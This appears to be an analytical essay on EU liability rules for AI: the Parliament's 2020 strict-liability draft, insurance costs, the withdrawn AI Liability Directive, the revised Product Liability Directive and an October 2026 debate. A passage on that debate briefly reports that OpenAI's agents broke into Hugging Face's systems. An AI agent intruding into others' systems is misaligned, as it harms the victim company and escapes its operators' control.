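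Suppose, using invented figures, that a delivery robot has a serious accident once in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of operation, and that nobody knows where in this range the true rate lies. If each accident costs €3 million, the most possible with shared limits, the expected cost is between €300 and €3,000 a year for each robot, before the insurer adds expenses and profit. A cautious insurer will charge for the upper end or refuse, and because insurance is compulsory, a refusal would keep the robot off the streets. The limits cap the cost of one accident, but the insurer still does not know how often accidents happen, and a faulty update could cause accidents with 1,000 robots at once.

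The risk is still insurable. Insurers have covered new machines with little data by starting with high premiums and adjusting them as claims came in, and robots record more about their own accidents than most machines do. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted producers to build in such recording where it was proportionate, and courts to presume in the victim's favour if the records were missing. The Parliament did not adopt that presumption. The expert group also considered compulsory insurance more suitable as harm became more frequent or severe and the operator less likely to be able to pay. A small firm with a fleet of robots fits that description well.

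A more serious problem for victims is that the 2020 draft lacks two protections found in EU law on car insurance. That law lets victims claim directly from the insurer and requires each country to have a body that pays when the driver was uninsured. Under the draft, if the delivery firm had failed to insure and then went bankrupt, the pedestrians would have to hope that the software company was liable and could pay.

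### What small firms would bear

The Parliament repeatedly promised a proportionate approach to small companies, but no article gives them lower limits or cheaper insurance. At the upper end of the invented range, a firm with five robots would have an expected accident cost of €15,000 a year, and its premium would be higher. Joint liability is a bigger worry, because a small software company with 30% of the control could have to pay the whole €2 million and then try to recover the delivery firm's share. Compulsory insurance should reduce the company's loss.

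One argument for the draft is that a single set of rules would save small firms from studying the law of every country they sell in. CEPS (2025), a think tank in Brussels, argued that the existing patchwork of national rules disproportionately harms small and medium-sized companies, and that only a few powerful American and Chinese firms can manage its complexity. The argument is sound for legal costs, but a firm that works only in one country with fault-based rules would gain little from harmonisation and would have to pay a new insurance premium.

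### Overlaps with product liability and national law

The draft regulation and the 1985 Product Liability Directive would apply side by side. A pedestrian who could prove a defect could still sue the robot's builder under the directive for the €500,000 excluded by the shared limit. An operator that had paid the victims could also seek its money back from the producer of a defective system.

When one company was both producer and operator, the European Parliament wanted the regulation to prevail over the directive if that company was the frontend operator or the only operator. A backend operator that qualified as a producer would instead come under the directive if there was a separate frontend operator. In the example, the software company's position would depend on whether software counts as a product, which lawyers were already disputing. The company would be strictly liable if software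 is not a product, but if it is, the pedestrians would have to prove a defect to claim from the company.

The Parliament made this problem worse in paragraph 8 of the resolution, where it asked the Commission to revise the directive so that backend operators would count as producers. The draft regulation covers a backend operator only if the directive does not already do so. If the Commission had accepted both the revision and the draft regulation, the new strict liability would have applied to almost no backend operators, and the delivery firm could have lost its simple claim for €600,000.

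Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, found that the concept of a backend operator created needless friction with the directive, and Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, noted that it left the responsibility of manufacturers unsettled. The Parliament included backend operators because a firm that keeps updating a robot may have more control over it than the firm that sends it out. However, the expert group had suggested a simpler way to reach them, by making producers liable for defects that arise after the sale while they still control the updates. Bertolini, a professor whom Delvaux had named among the proponents of the e-personality, preferred strict liability for one responsible operator in a later study for the Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025).

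Wagner also objected that the draft would restrict national rules on strict liability and force some countries to give up laws more generous to victims. In France, the pedestrians might have claimed their full €1.5 million each from the delivery firm as custodian of the robot. If the Commission listed the robot, Article 4 would probably override that rule and leave them with €1 million each. For unlisted systems, the Parliament wrote in recital 17 that stricter national laws could continue to apply, but it did not repeat this in Article 8.

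### The €498 billion estimate

The Parliament's researchers published an assessment of the economic case in September 2020. *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI* quotes their estimate that EU action on liability could add €54.8 billion to the EU economy by 2030 through more research and development, or about €498.3 billion with broader effects included. According to the method section, reproduced in Civile.it's *Dossier sulle responsabilità da Intelligenza artificiale* (2020), the researchers first estimated the net benefit of extra investment in AI research, then added effects such as fewer accidents, health and environmental gains, tax revenue and benefits to users. They also compared the liability rules of 19 member states and found large differences.

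About nine-tenths of the larger figure comes from the second step, so it depends heavily on how many accidents AI would prevent and how much liability rules would speed up AI adoption. The researchers called their results "preliminary" and warned that the two earlier studies they built on covered only particular sectors and types of impact. Their department, the European Parliamentary Research Service, had found quantification "difficult and inconclusive" in an earlier assessment of liability and insurance rules. CEPS still cited the €498.3 billion figure in 2025.

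The researchers also compared only common EU rules with separate action by the member states. They did not compare strict liability with a presumption of fault, or a limit of €2 million with one of €10 million. Their estimate is therefore tentative evidence for having a common law on AI liability, but provides almost no evidence on whether that law should look like Voss's. The European Parliament itself called in recital E for a careful impact assessment before any further legislative steps.

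## What the Commission and the member states did with the request for strict liability

The Commission responded to the 2020 request with two proposals on 28 September 2022, and neither made operators strictly liable. One revised the Product Liability Directive of 1985 and became law in 2024. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault and causation easier to prove in national courts, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

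### Easier proof instead of strict liability

The AI Liability Directive would have kept each country's fault rules but changed how victims prove their case. Article 3 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that might have caused harm. The proposal used the AI Act's definition of "high-risk" rather than the Parliament's list, which was blank. Someone who had not yet sued could apply for an order only after the company had refused a request, and had to show that a claim was plausible. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

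Article 4 was meant to help victims who could prove that a company was careless but not that its carelessness made the AI system act as it did. The court would presume this connection if the company had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of harm, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system, and the victim had proved that the system's output caused the damage. The company could rebut the presumption. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would apply only where the connection was excessively difficult to prove. It would not apply to private users who only switched a machine on and used it as intended, so the lawnmower owner would have been better off than under the 2020 draft.

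The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gave the example of a company that delivers packages by drone and ignores the instructions for use, in which case victims could ask for evidence. Similarly, if the delivery firm sent its robot onto crowded pavements against the manual's instructions, and the pedestrians proved this, a court could presume that the breach led to the swerve. In the harder version of the example, the firm followed every instruction, so the pedestrians would have lost because there was no breach on which to base the presumption.

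The Parliament's draft was more generous to injured people even for unlisted systems, because the operator had to disprove fault. The European Commission rejected reversing the burden of proof in this way, arguing that greater liability risks might hamper innovation and slow the uptake of AI.

### Why the Commission postponed strict liability

In its impact assessment, the Commission compared three options. The first was to make proof easier. The second added strict liability, coupled with compulsory insurance, for AI uses with a particular risk profile. The third was to make proof easier immediately and review the need for strict liability later. The Commission chose the third and described it as the highest-ranked, although it had tied with the first at 24 points out of 30, while the second scored 21.

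The European Commission waited partly because AI products capable of injuring the public at large were, in its words, "not yet widely available on the market". National legal traditions also differed, and insurers had little accident data. The Commission doubted that it could define the relevant systems precisely enough, and thought that making claims easier to prove might be enough. Its public consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate.

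Definition was a real problem, because the Parliament had left its own list of high-risk AI systems blank, and a company needs to know before it puts a robot on the street whether it must buy insurance. The cost of insurance was a weaker reason against strict liability. The Commission estimated that strict liability with compulsory insurance would raise liability premiums across the EU by €12.4 million to €37.6 million a year, compared with €5.4 million to €16.1 million for the measures on proof alone. Companies were already paying about €42 billion a year for general liability cover. The estimates are rough because they depend on assumed percentages, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor for the scheme to be unaffordable overall.

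Making fault easier to prove could not have been enough for people harmed by a careful operator, because there would be no fault to prove. Experience would have shown how common such cases are, which matters for deciding whether a special law is worthwhile, but the gap in fault-based liability exists even if they are rare.

Member states would have had two years from the directive's entry into force to put it into national law, and the review was due five years after that deadline. In the review, the Commission would have had to examine strict liability for operators and the need for insurance, with particular attention to "unwitting third parties", such as the two pedestrians. If the directive had entered into force in 2024, the review would have come in 2031, and any law on strict liability would have come later.

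### The studies of 2024 and 2025

The Parliament's legal affairs committee again made Voss rapporteur. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, work then stopped until the institutions had adopted the AI Act, and the committee asked for its own impact assessment.

*Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024) found that the Commission had explored too few options and cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* identifies strict liability with a cap on compensation as one of the neglected options. The Parliament had asked for this in 2020, so the Commission had turned down the request without properly assessing it.

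Hacker discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, and recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software in general. A regulation would prevent national versions from diverging, and courts would no longer have to decide whether a particular program counted as AI. He also wanted to cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks.

Bertolini made a fuller case for strict liability in July 2025. He argued that few victims had sued under the 1985 directive, fewer had won, and many claimants had relied on other national rules. The revised directive made proof easier, but liability still depended on a defect, and defects ought to be rare in a heavily regulated economy. Bertolini thought the AI Liability Directive would add little, because victims would have to prove so much before they could benefit from its presumption. Judges would also have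 had to fit it into very different national fault rules, and he expected them to fall back on national strict liability instead. He therefore thought keeping the directive unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it.

Bertolini preferred to make one operator strictly liable for each high-risk system. Pedestrians harmed by a delivery firm's system, for example, would sue the firm, which could insure itself, include the cost in its prices and recover money from the builder or the software company. As a second choice, he would have accepted a clearly defined fault-based rule for these systems.

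A single defendant would simplify the lawsuit, but if the delivery firm were bankrupt and uninsured, the pedestrians would be worse off than under the 2020 draft because they could no longer use strict liability against the software company. By "high-risk", Bertolini meant the AI Act's category, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* explains, so his rule would also cover recruitment software, which has little to do with accidents.

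He had better grounds for warning that countries would adopt their own rules if the EU did not. Germany had already legislated on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI.

### The withdrawal

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Voss warned of a "Wild West", and supporters of the directive blamed pressure from the technology industry. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that Voss argued the EU had 27 different liability laws and could perhaps combine them, but was prepared to drop the text if it added no value.

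In May, the Parliament's internal market committee voted by 32 to 15 to reject the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. It had concluded that the member states were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

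The Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week*, compared the idea with a similar case over a patent bill. On 3 December the legal affairs committee decided against a challenge, according to Digital Policy Alert, so no judge examined whether the withdrawal respected the limits the Court of Justice had set in 2015.

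Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, defended the decision in the plenary on 22 October 2026. He told Members that the Commission had supported the directive but met "big reluctance by the Council", and that the Parliament and the Council had not reached an agreement and were not likely to reach one soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

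His account of the Council is consistent with the reason given in 2025. The lack of agreement with the Parliament is less revealing, because the plenary had never voted on the directive, and Stieffatre's report put such a vote in early 2026 at the earliest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, pointed out that the withdrawal was also part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Whatever the motives, the governments had resisted a text much milder than the Parliament's 2020 draft, which suggests that strict liability would have had even less chance.

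### The revised Product Liability Directive

The other half of the 2022 package became law as Directive 2024/2853. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The new directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. If a robot sold in 2025 injures somebody in 2027, the old rules will normally apply.

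Software now counts as a product, which had been disputed. A company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand is a manufacturer and cannot exclude its liability to victims by contract. If a defect causes injury, psychological harm or the loss of data that victims do not use professionally, the company must compensate them, and they do not have to prove fault. It also remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, much as the expert group suggested in 2019.

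The directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA contrasts the directive with an October 2026 warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give their login details to an AI agent must bear any losses themselves. A European customer in that position could not use the directive to recover the money from the agent's seller.

Victims still have to prove a defect, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases, such as when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Bertolini criticised the legislators for letting manufacturers keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

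If the delivery robot is new enough to fall under the revised directive, each pedestrian can sue both the builder and the software company for the full €1.5 million. They have a good chance of a presumption in their favour, since swerving into people is a fairly obvious malfunction. As before, the directive does not cover the shop's business property, and the delivery firm is not normally liable under it. If the court finds no defect, all three victims must turn to national law, which allows claims against more defendants and for more kinds of damage but usually requires proof of fault, as the European Commission acknowledged in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022). They would have to prove that the delivery firm was careless and that its carelessness caused their losses, unless they live in a country such as France, where the firm may be strictly liable.

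### The debate of October 2026

The plenary debate in which Síkela spoke was about international rules for AI, but much of it dealt with liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Members had also asked for this in written question E-10-2026-003743. The Commission appears not to have published a reply by early December.

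Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act. She argued that if a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable, and that AI companies should be treated the same way. The comparison supports the revised Product Liability Directive more than it supports a new law, because an exploding charger is plainly defective. Her better argument was that liability should extend to the testing and development of AI. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. The revised directive would give little help to a company in that position, because it compensates individuals and applies to products already on the market or in service.

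Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet". She said that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. The concern about competitiveness is legitimate, but liability rules do not necessarily reduce competitiveness. In 2022 the European Commission had estimated that its directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the European AI market, mainly by making the law more predictable across borders. That forecast is uncertain, and it did not measure the effect of strict liability alone.

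Kokalari's appeal to the AI Act is less convincing. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped negotiate the Act, had argued in an interview shortly before the debate that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed. Soares also reports Benifei's view that the withdrawal left victims having to prove fault and causation, which is difficult, especially when an AI system makes autonomous decisions. The Commission made much the same point in 2022, writing that the Act's requirements "do not provide for compensation of the injured person". A breach of the Act may help a victim prove fault under national law, but the Act contains no general right to damages.

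Voss, who belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would include compulsory testing before AI systems enter the market, incident reporting and liability requirements. Inspectors might prevent some accidents for which a court could only award compensation. But Voss would need the agreement of many governments outside the EU, and the Council had not even accepted modest rules on proof.

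When the Commission withdrew the directive, it undertook to assess whether a new one was warranted, as Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) recalled on 10 November. The liberal group wanted that assessment to consider how easily families can obtain redress when a child is harmed. The revised directive covers psychological harm, but a family would still have to establish that the chatbot was defective, though a presumption might help.
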